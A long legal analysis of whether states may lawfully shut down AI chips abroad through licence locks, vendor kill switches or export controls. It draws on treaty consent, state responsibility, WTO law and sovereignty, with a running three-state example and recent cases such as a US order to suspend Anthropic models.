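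Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its Assembly so decides. A 1999 protocol gives the West African bloc ECOWAS a broader power, which also covers the overthrow of an elected government. ECOWAS threatened to use force in Niger after the coup of July 2023, and the new military rulers objected. This raised the question of whether Niger's earlier consent was enough to make force lawful.

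According to Buchan and Tsagourias, Erika de Wet, a specialist in the law on military assistance, argues that a state that has consented to force in advance must consent again at the time of the intervention, because custom lets it withdraw its consent at any moment. Some of her evidence comes from Burundi, which the African Union told in December 2015 to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention under Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and the Union gave up the plan.

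Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the Union may have backed down because the violence was not grave enough, or because it had not exhausted other options. They add that a government that massacres its own people would never invite outsiders in, so requiring fresh consent would make these clauses useless. In their view, Niger's consent lasted until it completed its withdrawal from ECOWAS.

Even these defenders of lasting consent accept that it ends once the state has properly left. Niger gave notice in January 2024 and left a year later, so on their view ECOWAS could have relied on the protocol only until then. By the same reasoning, A's safest time to use a permission in the AI treaty to shut down B's chips would be during B's 12-month notice period, provided that the conditions for a shutdown were met.

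### The limit set by peremptory norms

Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, neither consent nor any other excuse can justify a breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that the international community accepts as allowing no exceptions. Examples are the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention.

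Lawyers disagree about whether advance consent to force falls under this ban. Giorgio Gaja, who reported to the International Law Commission on the responsibility of international organisations, thought that a state could consent to a specific intervention but not give another state a general right to intervene "on its own initiative". Olivier Corten likewise holds that any real use of force requires consent given at the time. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the UN Charter's ban on force does not cover force used with consent, whether the consent is old or new, and that this ban is not a peremptory norm in any case. Opinion is also divided on the African Union's clause, Article 4(h). Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* describes one view that any action under the clause without the Security Council's approval is an unlawful use of force, unless it is self-defence.

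Gaja's objection is the hardest for A to meet because it concerns who makes the decision. In the African Union, an assembly in which the target state has a seat decides, whereas a chip lock might leave the decision to A alone. But the objection applies only if the shutdown amounts to force. The Commission does not list the ordinary rule against intervening in another state's affairs as a peremptory norm, so B could validly consent in advance to a shutdown that would otherwise break only that rule.

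The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more open to challenge, because one clause allows military strikes against a former party. Its drafters rely on self-defence as well as consent. But if a tribunal decided that the clause conflicted with a peremptory norm, the whole treaty could be void, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not allow the clause to be separated from the rest in such a case. Negotiators who want a chip lock to last would be wise to put it in a separate treaty from any permission to strike data centres.

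### Drafting a consent that survives

The simplest solution is a survival clause. B could agree that, for ten years after leaving, the other parties may withhold licences for any chip delivered under the treaty that is used for a training run above the limit. Article 70 allows such a clause. If B then left and started such a run, A could let the licences of the 70,000 chips owned by B's government and company lapse, and B could not cancel its consent by protesting. If the shutdown amounted to force, however, B could still revoke its consent under de Wet's argument.

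B is unlikely to accept such a clause unless A must keep signing licences while B stays below the limit. The clause should also forbid B from removing the locks. It would not cover unlocked chips that B bought elsewhere. It also would not bind C, so the parties might allow foreign companies to install locked chips in B only if their home states had consented too.

Another option is for B never to own the chips. A's vendor could lease them to B's government and company and take them back when the treaty ended. At the price of about $31,250 per chip implied by the figures in the first section, the vendor would have to finance:

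70,000 chips × $31,250 ≈ $2.2 billion

The lease would weaken any claim by B that A had destroyed B's property. A might still have violated B's sovereignty, because the chips would be on B's territory and ownership does not give a foreign government a right to act there. B could also pass a law taking over the chips. It might then owe compensation, but A would still lack B's consent.

The parties could instead put the lock in a separate treaty with no exit clause, which would stay in force if B withdrew from the AI treaty. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General took the position that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed.

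If the lock agreement says nothing about withdrawal, though, B could argue under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention that the nature of the agreement implies a right to leave on 12 months' notice. B could also argue under Article 62 that the AI treaty, which no longer binds it, was an essential basis of its consent to the locks. The parties could answer both arguments in the agreement by ruling out withdrawal for a fixed period and stating that the locks remain whether or not B belongs to the AI treaty. Those terms would amount to a survival clause, which would be simpler to put in the main treaty. A lease could support that clause by making clear who must get the chips back.

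### What the chip's owner agreed to

B's private company may have accepted terms of sale that let the vendor stop the company's 40,000 chips, which could defeat a claim against the vendor for breach of contract. Those terms are not consent by B under Article 20, which concerns the consent of states, and a company cannot waive its government's right to object to what A does on B's territory. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a company can waive even its government's right to take up the company's own claim. The 1965 convention on investment disputes suspends that right when an investor and the host state have agreed to arbitrate under the convention.

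If State B accepts a survival clause, it gives up its own right to complain about a shutdown that the clause covers, but the company keeps whatever rights it has under its contract. State C has not consented, even if its cloud company accepted the same terms as everyone else.

B's government is both a state and a customer, which makes its 30,000 chips the hardest case. Suppose an official in its procurement office accepted the vendor's standard terms. The Commission notes that authority to consent depends on the rule involved. For example, an official who can permit a search of an embassy may have no power to permit a foreign military base. A procurement officer can probably bind the government to a contract, but probably cannot give a foreign state the power to shut down its computers. The terms would probably also name only the vendor, so A could hardly rely on them for a shutdown it ordered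 itself.

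## When a vendor's kill switch counts as an act of state

If State B never consented to the shutdown, or its consent has expired, State A may still answer that a private company, the vendor, switched off the chips. A can make this argument when the vendor signs the firmware and sends the disabling command itself, but not when A's own regulator holds the licence key and refuses to sign.

B can complain separately about what the vendor did to the chips and about what A did beforehand, such as ordering the vendor to act or passing a law that left it little choice. A's orders and laws are A's own acts whatever the vendor's legal status, so B may have a claim against A even if the vendor's act counts as private conduct. The distinction also affects how much A is responsible for if the vendor did more than A asked.

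### How a company's act becomes a state's

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, whatever the organ's function or rank. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials disobey orders, as long as they act in their official capacity. The International Law Commission cites the *Caire* case, in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had acted under cover of their status as officers. Similarly, state A would be responsible for a rogue official at its regulator who refused to sign state B's licences. It would not be responsible for the acts of a thief who stole the regulator's key, though state B might complain that state A had guarded the key badly.

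Article 5 covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using that authority. In the Commission's example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. A's vendor would fall under this article if a statute made it the licensing authority for exported chips. B would not need to show that A told the vendor to refuse B's licences, because Article 5 applies even if a company has full discretion over how it uses its authority.

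The category is narrow, however, because the law must give a company public authority, not merely regulate what it does. The chip-tracking duty in the amendment to the US defence bill, for instance, looks like ordinary regulation and probably would not make Nvidia a public authority.

Most disputes about a vendor would therefore depend on Article 8, which covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, in a study of how the article applies to cyber operations, reads these as three independent tests, and the Commission agrees that meeting any one of them is enough. The instructions test is the easiest to apply, since it is met when a state tells the vendor to disable the chips and the vendor does so. The control test matters most when there is no evidence of an instruction.

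The standard for control comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that the United States was responsible for everything the contras did. In passages that the Commission quotes, the Court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed their abuses. Heavy subsidies and general dependence did not prove this. The United States was still responsible for its own support for the contras.

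The Court applied the test again in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, which concerned the massacre of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the state must exercise effective control over each operation in which violations occur, or give instructions for it. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade ordered or controlled the massacre. The Court also found that the Bosnian Serb army had too much autonomy to count as a state organ, which would have required complete dependence on Belgrade.

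A chip vendor normally has even more autonomy. It may rely on A for export permits and government contracts, and A may own shares in it, but none of this makes a shutdown A's act. The Commission treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public powers or the state uses its ownership to achieve a particular result. B would have to show that A was connected to this particular shutdown.

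The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, "overall control", in its 1999 *Tadić* decision. This would not help B, because the tribunal meant the test for organised armed groups. For private individuals and other groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later public approval.

### A direct order

The clearest recent example concerns access to AI models, not chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to the American developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required it to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic disabled both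 models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The department let some vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The Commerce Department is an organ of the United States, so its order was an act of the United States under Article 4. Anthropic's compliance was probably one too, under Article 8. A company can act on a state's instructions even if it publicly disagrees with them, as Anthropic did. One could object that Article 8 is meant for people who act on a state's behalf, while a company that obeys a regulator is only trying to avoid penalties. Even if that is right, the order itself is still an act of the United States.

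CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But the directive already covered every foreign national, so the users Anthropic cut off unnecessarily were Americans, whose losses would not ordinarily give another state a claim.

Suppose A orders the vendor to disable the 30,000 chips that B's government owns, but the vendor sends the command to all 100,000 because that is easier. When an act goes beyond a state's instructions, the Commission asks whether it was incidental to the task or clearly outside it. A could fairly argue that disabling the other 70,000 was the vendor's own act. That argument would fail if A had effective control of the operation or if the vendor was exercising public authority under Article 5.

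B would also have to prove that there was an order. Washington never published the June letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes "is informed" letters, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The evidence came out anyway. Anthropic described the order the same day, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told the company that a licence was "no longer required".

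If the vendor kept quiet, B would have much less evidence. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controls the place where the proof would be, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. B's task would be easier if the vendor challenged the order in court, because the lawsuit could put the order on the public record. Microsoft has promised to bring such a challenge against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, according to *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025).

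The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the June order applied equally to American allies, including Canada, France, Germany, Britain and Japan. The foreign reactions Bracy collected in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* were political. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Neither accused the United States of breaking international law, and no government appears to have done so. However, HSF Kramer reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the directive in a lawsuit.

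The lack of legal protest is weak evidence that such orders are lawful, because the controls lasted only 18 days and allied governments had reasons to keep any objections private.

### Requests and sanctions laws

A government may get what it wants without issuing an order. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. HSF Kramer notes that later that month the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 model to approved organisations.

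If A only asked its vendor to disable B's chips, the request would still be A's act. The Commission takes this view of "administrative guidance" to private companies, citing among other decisions a 1988 trade panel report on Japan's dealings with its semiconductor makers. The vendor's response is harder to attribute to A, because a company that is free to refuse may not be acting on instructions. A tribunal would want to know what, if anything, A had threatened to do if the vendor refused.

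A general sanctions law leaves even more of the decision to the company. In July 2025 the European Union put Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49.13 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, on its sanctions list. The listing barred people and companies under EU jurisdiction from making "economic resources" available to Nayara, and the European Commission's guidance says these can include services. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service just before a hearing.

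Christakis (2025) reports in *When Governments Pull the Plug* that there is no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to cut or restore the service. He thinks Microsoft probably suspended the service to avoid a possible violation and then looked for a lawful way to resume it. On those facts, the listing was the EU's act and the suspension was Microsoft's. India's government objected to the listing, saying that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions".

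Christakis also argues that the listing predictably caused the shutdown. Predictability does not turn a company's decision into an act of state, but it may increase what a state owes. Under Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state must repair the injury its wrongful act caused, and tribunals sometimes consider whether the injury was foreseeable. Suppose A's sanctions law was itself unlawful and covered only B's government, but the vendor disabled all 100,000 chips out of caution. B could argue that A should pay for the 70,000 chips the law did not cover, because their shutdown was a foreseeable result of the law.

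A would also be responsible if it refused its vendor a licence to restore service. The refusal would be A's own act, and A could no longer blame the cutoff on the vendor's caution. The US granted such a licence to the software company Adobe, which had announced in October 2019 that it would cut off Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. Adobe obtained the licence and restored service within weeks.

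Sometimes the basic facts are disputed. In May and June 2025, after the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, news reports said that Microsoft had blocked his email account. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court. Both statements could be true if Microsoft cut off one user and continued to serve the institution, but the public evidence does not show whether that happened. A claimant would have to establish who disabled the account before arguing that they acted for the United States.

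### When the vendor acts on its own policy

The vendor may also disable B's chips for its own reasons, for example because B started a training run above the old treaty limit in breach of the vendor's terms of sale. If A did not order, request or legally require the shutdown, the act is the vendor's alone, even if A welcomes the result.

The shutdown could still become A's act later, because Article 11 attributes conduct to a state that "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The International Court of Justice held that this made the continuing occupation an act of Iran.

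According to the Commission, a state does not adopt a private act just by approving of it verbally. If A's president congratulates the vendor, the shutdown remains private. If A announces that the chips will stay off until B rejoins the treaty, and the vendor keeps them off for that reason, A has probably adopted the shutdown. The Commission sees good reason to apply a clear and unqualified adoption retroactively, so A might also be responsible for the shutdown before its announcement.

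### Keys held by several states or an international body

Suppose nine states hold keys to another state's chips, and the chips stop only if at least four of them refuse to authorize their operation. Each refusal is an act of the state that refuses. Under Article 47 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can bring a claim against any of them, but it cannot recover more than its loss.

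B could therefore pursue A alone. Nauru similarly sued only Australia over phosphate mining that took place while Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the island, and the International Court of Justice allowed the case to proceed. The Court left open whether Australia would owe all the compensation or only a share. Australia later settled for an amount that matched Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

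A might also have pressed another key holder to refuse. Article 17, reproduced in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, makes a state responsible if it knowingly "directs and controls" another state's wrongful act and the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. Article 17 requires both direction and control, whereas either is enough for a private company. Persuading an ally to withhold its signature would not meet this standard.

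Different rules apply if the key belongs to an international organisation, as it might under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The Articles on State Responsibility do not cover the responsibility of organisations, which the International Law Commission addressed separately in *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011). That text also covers the EU's listing of Nayara. If the organisation has its own legal personality, a refusal to sign would normally be its act, and B could not sue it before the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states.

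A could not always avoid responsibility by acting through the organisation. Under Article 61 of the 2011 text, a member state is responsible if it evades one of its own obligations by causing the organisation to do what the state could not lawfully do itself. An ordinary vote for a shutdown would probably not be enough to make the state responsible. If the members instead set up a joint office without separate legal personality, its refusal would be the act of every state that ran it, much as a joint authority for a boundary river acts for both of its states.

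### A's duty to restrain the vendor

If none of these rules makes the shutdown A's act, B could still argue that A should have stopped its vendor. In *Corfu Channel*, mines off Albania's coast damaged British warships. Yugoslavia had apparently laid them, but Albania was responsible because it knew or should have known about them and failed to warn the ships. The Court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The standard, known as due diligence, requires a state to make reasonable efforts but not to guarantee success.

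A claim that a state failed to prevent harm can succeed even when the harm cannot be attributed to that state. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia was not responsible for the Srebrenica massacre itself but had violated its duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. Bosnia had to prove only that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the killings and manifestly failed to use them, not that trying would have worked. A state would usually have at least as much influence over a chip vendor on its own territory as Serbia had over those forces.

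But Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, and no comparable treaty covers chips. B would have to rely on the general duty, and governments disagree about how far it applies to computer operations. Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. UN expert groups have included a similar principle only among their voluntary norms.

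B would also have to show that the vendor's act was contrary to B's rights. A company that stops providing a commercial service may break a contract, but A has no general duty to make its companies serve foreign customers. B's claim would be stronger if B warned A that the vendor was about to send a command that would halt a hospital's records system, and A had the legal power to stop the vendor but did nothing. If A learned of the command only after the chips had stopped, B could at most complain that A did not then make the vendor restore them.

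A treaty could remove most of this uncertainty. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. An AI treaty could likewise make each party responsible for any shutdown by a vendor under its jurisdiction, whether or not the party ordered it. B would need that article to remain in force after B withdrew from the treaty, and A would need B's consent to remain in force as well.

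## Letting a licence lapse and sending a disabling command

If State A's regulator stops signing licences for the chips in State B, the refusal is an act of State A, but it may be only retorsion. A draft UN commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility defines retorsion as unfriendly conduct that is "not inconsistent with any international obligation" of the state engaging in it. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, gives trade embargoes as an example. But an embargo is not retorsion if a treaty forbids it. When the United States stopped trading with Nicaragua, it had signed a treaty that forbade such an embargo.

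### The right to stop trading

In the 1980s the United States put economic pressure on Nicaragua's government by ending its aid, cutting the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent in September 1983, and banning all trade on 1 May 1985. In paragraph 276 of its 1986 judgment, the ICJ held that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit", unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to.

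The United States did have such an obligation under a 1956 treaty with Nicaragua, which guaranteed freedom of commerce and gave each country's ships access to the other's ports. Washington gave notice to end the treaty on the day it announced the embargo, but the notice would not take effect for a year. The Court found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo breached the treaty. The treaty had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the Court had no evidence of how Nicaragua had become a threat in May 1985, when its policies had not changed for four years.

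The Court was more lenient about the other measures. It did not think the sugar cut went far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it thought ending aid, which is voluntary, could do so only in exceptional circumstances.

If A and B had a similar commercial treaty that covered licences, A could not stop signing them on the day it gave notice. The allowance in Petrie's example lasts about 6.8 days, so A would have to sign about 54 more licences for each chip during the notice year (365 ÷ 6.8). A smaller allowance might be easier to defend than a complete refusal, as the sugar cut was, but it could still breach a specific clause.

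### Five ways to act against the chips

State A can do more than refuse to sign. The table lists five steps it could take, from mildest to most severe, assuming that A has promised B nothing and B has not consented.

| What A does | Effect on the 100,000 chips in B | Does A need an excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell more chips | None; they keep working | No |
| Declines to renew licences | They stop as their allowances run out | Probably not, if the lock was there at the sale |
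| Revokes licences that are still running | They lose time that A had already granted | Probably, if A sends a signal to enforce it |
| Has the vendor push an update that stops them | They stop when they install it | Probably |
| Damages them for good | Their owners must replace them | Yes |

Paragraph 276 protects decisions such as refusing new sales. B keeps the chips it has but does not get the new ones it had hoped to buy.

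Revocation is harder to classify because the design Petrie describes has no way to take a licence back. Once a chip has stored a signed licence, it can use the whole allowance. A could declare the licence void, which would not stop the chip, or have the vendor send the chip an instruction to stop, which would be a disabling command. For an owner without spare licences, revocation would bring the shutdown forward by a week at most, so A would usually be wiser to wait for the licence to run out.

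An update that stops the chips changes how machines on B's territory work, so A can no longer say that it is only withholding something. Governments disagree about whether this alone violates B's sovereignty, but it carries a legal risk that refusing a sale does not. The update could also be hard to undo. The chips reject firmware older than a minimum version, so if the vendor made the update the new minimum, the owners could not reinstall the earlier firmware. Only the vendor could restore the chips, by signing a newer version.

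Some proposed locks would work automatically, without a signal or a refusal from A. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely, or automatically once they exceed a set threshold. With an automatic lock, A's conduct would be setting the threshold before the sale. If B knew the threshold when it bought the chips, the case would resemble letting a licence lapse. If A lowered the threshold afterwards through an update, that would resemble sending a disabling command.

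Permanent damage is the clearest case, because A's right to stop trading does not include a right to destroy what it has already sold. Petrie mentions hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it, and A might find a way to trigger this from abroad. Doing so would destroy property worth about $3.1 billion, nearly a third of which belongs to a company from State C.

### Whether a lapse is an omission

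State A would say that letting a licence lapse is an omission, which is wrongful only if A had a duty to act. Its regulator signs licences at home and sends them abroad as a service. When the regulator stops sending them, nothing crosses B's border, and each chip still performs all the work A authorised. On this view, A is like a country that built a nuclear reactor abroad and later stops selling fuel for it.

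State B would reply that a reactor physically needs fuel, whereas a chip can compute without a licence and halts only because someone put a lock in it. A created the dependence and set the default to "off", so the chip stops because A designed it to. Petrie's paper supports this, since it suggests choosing a number of licences per chip that reduces the burden on owners while "retaining the ability to halt AI chip usage in an emergency". B could add that the effect would have been the same if the chips had run by default and A had sent a signal to stop them, so A should not be able to change which law applies by choosing a different default.

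B's reply refutes the idea that an omission is harmless in itself. In its commentary on Article 2, the International Law Commission finds no difference in principle between acts and omissions, and accepts that an omission can be hard to separate from the surrounding circumstances. But calling the lapse an act does not make it unlawful, because B still has to identify a rule that A has broken. The US embargo on Nicaragua was plainly an act, since the president ordered it, and the ICJ still judged it by what the United States had promised.

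B's case would be strongest if A had a duty to renew. That duty could come from a supply agreement, a clause of the AI treaty that survives B's exit, or a public promise. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the ICJ held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If A's president had publicly promised that every owner who stayed below the training limit would always get licences, B could try to hold A to that.

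Reliance on renewals is weaker evidence. B might point out that its hospitals and companies had built their systems around the chips after years of automatic renewals. In 2018, however, the ICJ rejected Bolivia's argument that Chile had to negotiate over access to the Pacific because of expectations Chile had raised. The Court found no general rule that legitimate expectations create obligations between states. A state can be barred from going back on a clear representation if another state relied on it and was harmed by doing so. But a licence with a stated time limit is poor evidence of a representation that it will always be renewed.

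It also matters who installed the lock and when. If the lock was in the chips when B bought them, and the seller disclosed it, B accepted machines that would stop without renewal. B did not thereby consent to every shutdown, but it is hard to argue that A later interfered with the chips. But if A had the lock added after the sale through a firmware update, as Petrie's design allows, A would have altered working machines in B, and a lapse a few weeks later would disable them. A tribunal ought to treat the update and the lapse together as a delayed disabling command.

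If the chips were openly locked and A never promised to renew the licence, A has the better argument, and the lapse is probably retorsion. B might still argue that A used the lapse to coerce it, but that argument depends on the pressure on B's choices, not on whether A acted or merely refused to act.

### Export restrictions under trade law

Most states have made at least one relevant promise by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article XI, members may not prohibit or restrict exports to one another, "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". Duties and taxes are allowed, and there are a few exceptions. If A and B are both members, refusing to sell B any more chips would normally breach Article XI. A measure can also comply with one treaty but breach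 another. In 1984, a GATT panel ruled that the sugar cut the ICJ later tolerated broke the rules on sharing out import quotas.

Article XI fits a licence lapse less well, because the chips have already left A and the lapse stops no goods at a border. B could argue that A now exports a licence file to each chip every week, but WTO members have disagreed for decades about whether electronic transmissions are goods, services or something else. B could also challenge the requirement to fit locks, arguing that A lets chips leave only on restrictive terms. That argument is more promising, but B would be challenging a condition of sale rather than the shutdown itself. If licensing is a service, a separate WTO agreement applies, and A's duties under it depend largely on which services it agreed to open to foreign customers.

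Even if there is a breach, A could rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms and other supplies for a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The 1956 treaty with Nicaragua did not contain the words "it considers", which is one reason the ICJ held that it could decide for itself whether the embargo was necessary.

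A WTO panel first interpreted the exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel could not review its security decisions, and the United States, a third party, also argued that the exception is self-judging. The panel disagreed and decided that a panel must determine objectively whether there is an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political or economic differences are not enough. The state must then say what its security interests are, and its measures must be at least plausible as a way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test.

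On this reading, B's withdrawal from an AI treaty would not in itself be an emergency. A would have a better case if B had also expelled inspectors, moved its chips to hidden sites and begun a training run that A's government had publicly called a threat to its population. A could also use the clause on military supplies for any of the 30,000 government chips that served B's armed forces. Unlike excuses based on B's misconduct, the exception depends on A's security and not on anyone's wrongdoing, so A could also use it against State C.

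The United States has not accepted the 2019 reading. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the appeal, and this kept the rulings from becoming binding. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. A could also block a ruling for B by appealing, unless both had joined the interim arrangement under which some members arbitrate their appeals.

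### The US rule on remote access

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips shows how a state can withhold computing power by licence. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, the rule is meant to stop data centres in third countries from being used to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for Chinese customers, and for those from other countries under a US arms embargo, as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is:

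12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The cloud company in the running example has 30,000 chips, about 40 times as many.

The rule covers chips that are already abroad. As Morrison Foerster point out, a data centre may need a licence if it starts serving such customers after the original export, even if its present operator had no part in that export. The United States previously claimed less authority. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations.

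Data centres that were already over the limit and do not get a licence in time "face future export restrictions", meaning that the United States threatens to refuse them new chips. This is the mildest step in the table.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. These five countries may have the clearest claim under trade law, because the GATT generally forbids members to restrict exports to some members but not others. The United States would answer that the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and that its own security is at stake. Under the 2019 reading, it would also have to show an emergency or a link to military supplies,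 and it would probably cite China for both.

None of the early objections was framed as a legal claim of this kind. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that Singapore was studying the rule and wanted its legitimate businesses to keep their access. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry came closer to trade law when a spokesperson said, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), that the restrictions undermined market rules and the international trade order, but the spokesperson did not name an agreement that they broke. The ministry also threatened "countermeasures". In the legal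 sense, these would require an earlier breach by the United States, but the ministry may only have meant retaliation.

China made the formal argument in December 2022, when it asked for WTO consultations over earlier American controls on chip exports and cited Article XI. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security.

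## Sovereignty and non-intervention

Trade law helps State B only if both states belong to the WTO and State A's security defence fails. B can also rely on two rules of customary international law, which bind A whatever treaties it has signed. The rule on sovereignty protects a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. The rule on non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. A can break either rule without using force. Over the past decade, many governments have explained their views on how these rules apply to cyber operations. They had hackers in mind, not chips sold with built-in locks, but their statements are the closest guide available.

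### Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual

Most discussions of sovereignty start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a set of 154 rules published in 2017 by experts convened by the CCDCOE. The manual is not a treaty, but governments often cite it. Under Rule 4, a state "must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State" (quoted in Wheatley, 2023, *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*). The experts proposed two tests for a violation, and an operation that meets either one is unlawful.

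One test concerns effects on the other state's territory. Physical damage is the clearest case, so a command that burned out B's chips would meet the test. A command that only stopped the chips would cause a loss of functionality. The experts agreed that this could be enough, but not on how much loss was needed. Some required that the owner have to repair or replace physical parts. Others would also count a machine that needs its operating system reinstalled.

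The territorial test applies regardless of who owns the chips. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* explains that a state's authority extends to public and private infrastructure within its borders. B could therefore complain about all 100,000 chips, including the 30,000 that belong to the cloud company from State C. C could not make the same complaint, because the chips are not on its territory, and would have to rely on whatever rights the company has.

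The other test is whether the operation interferes with or takes over functions that belong to governments alone. It does not require damage. Chatham House, a London research institute, lists foreign and military affairs, legislation, policing and the administration of justice, and excludes commercial matters. Canada's longer list includes health care, elections and tax collection, and the services on which they depend.

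### Where governments stand

Britain denies that Rule 4 is law. It accepts sovereignty as a principle from which other rules follow, but not as a separate rule that a cyber operation could break. Most governments that have taken a position say it is such a rule, but they disagree about how much harm an operation must cause to break it. The last column of the table applies their views to a disabling command sent to B's chips.

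| Government or body | When a remote operation breaches sovereignty | A disabling command sent to B's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Never by itself; it must break some other rule | Lawful unless it is intervention, force or a treaty breach |
| Israel | Unclear, because states already act on foreign networks for defence and policing | No clear answer |
| New Zealand | Not every intrusion counts, nor every effect on territory | Depends on the harm |
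| Canada | Significant harm, or significant effects on governmental functions | Probably a breach if the chips stay off |
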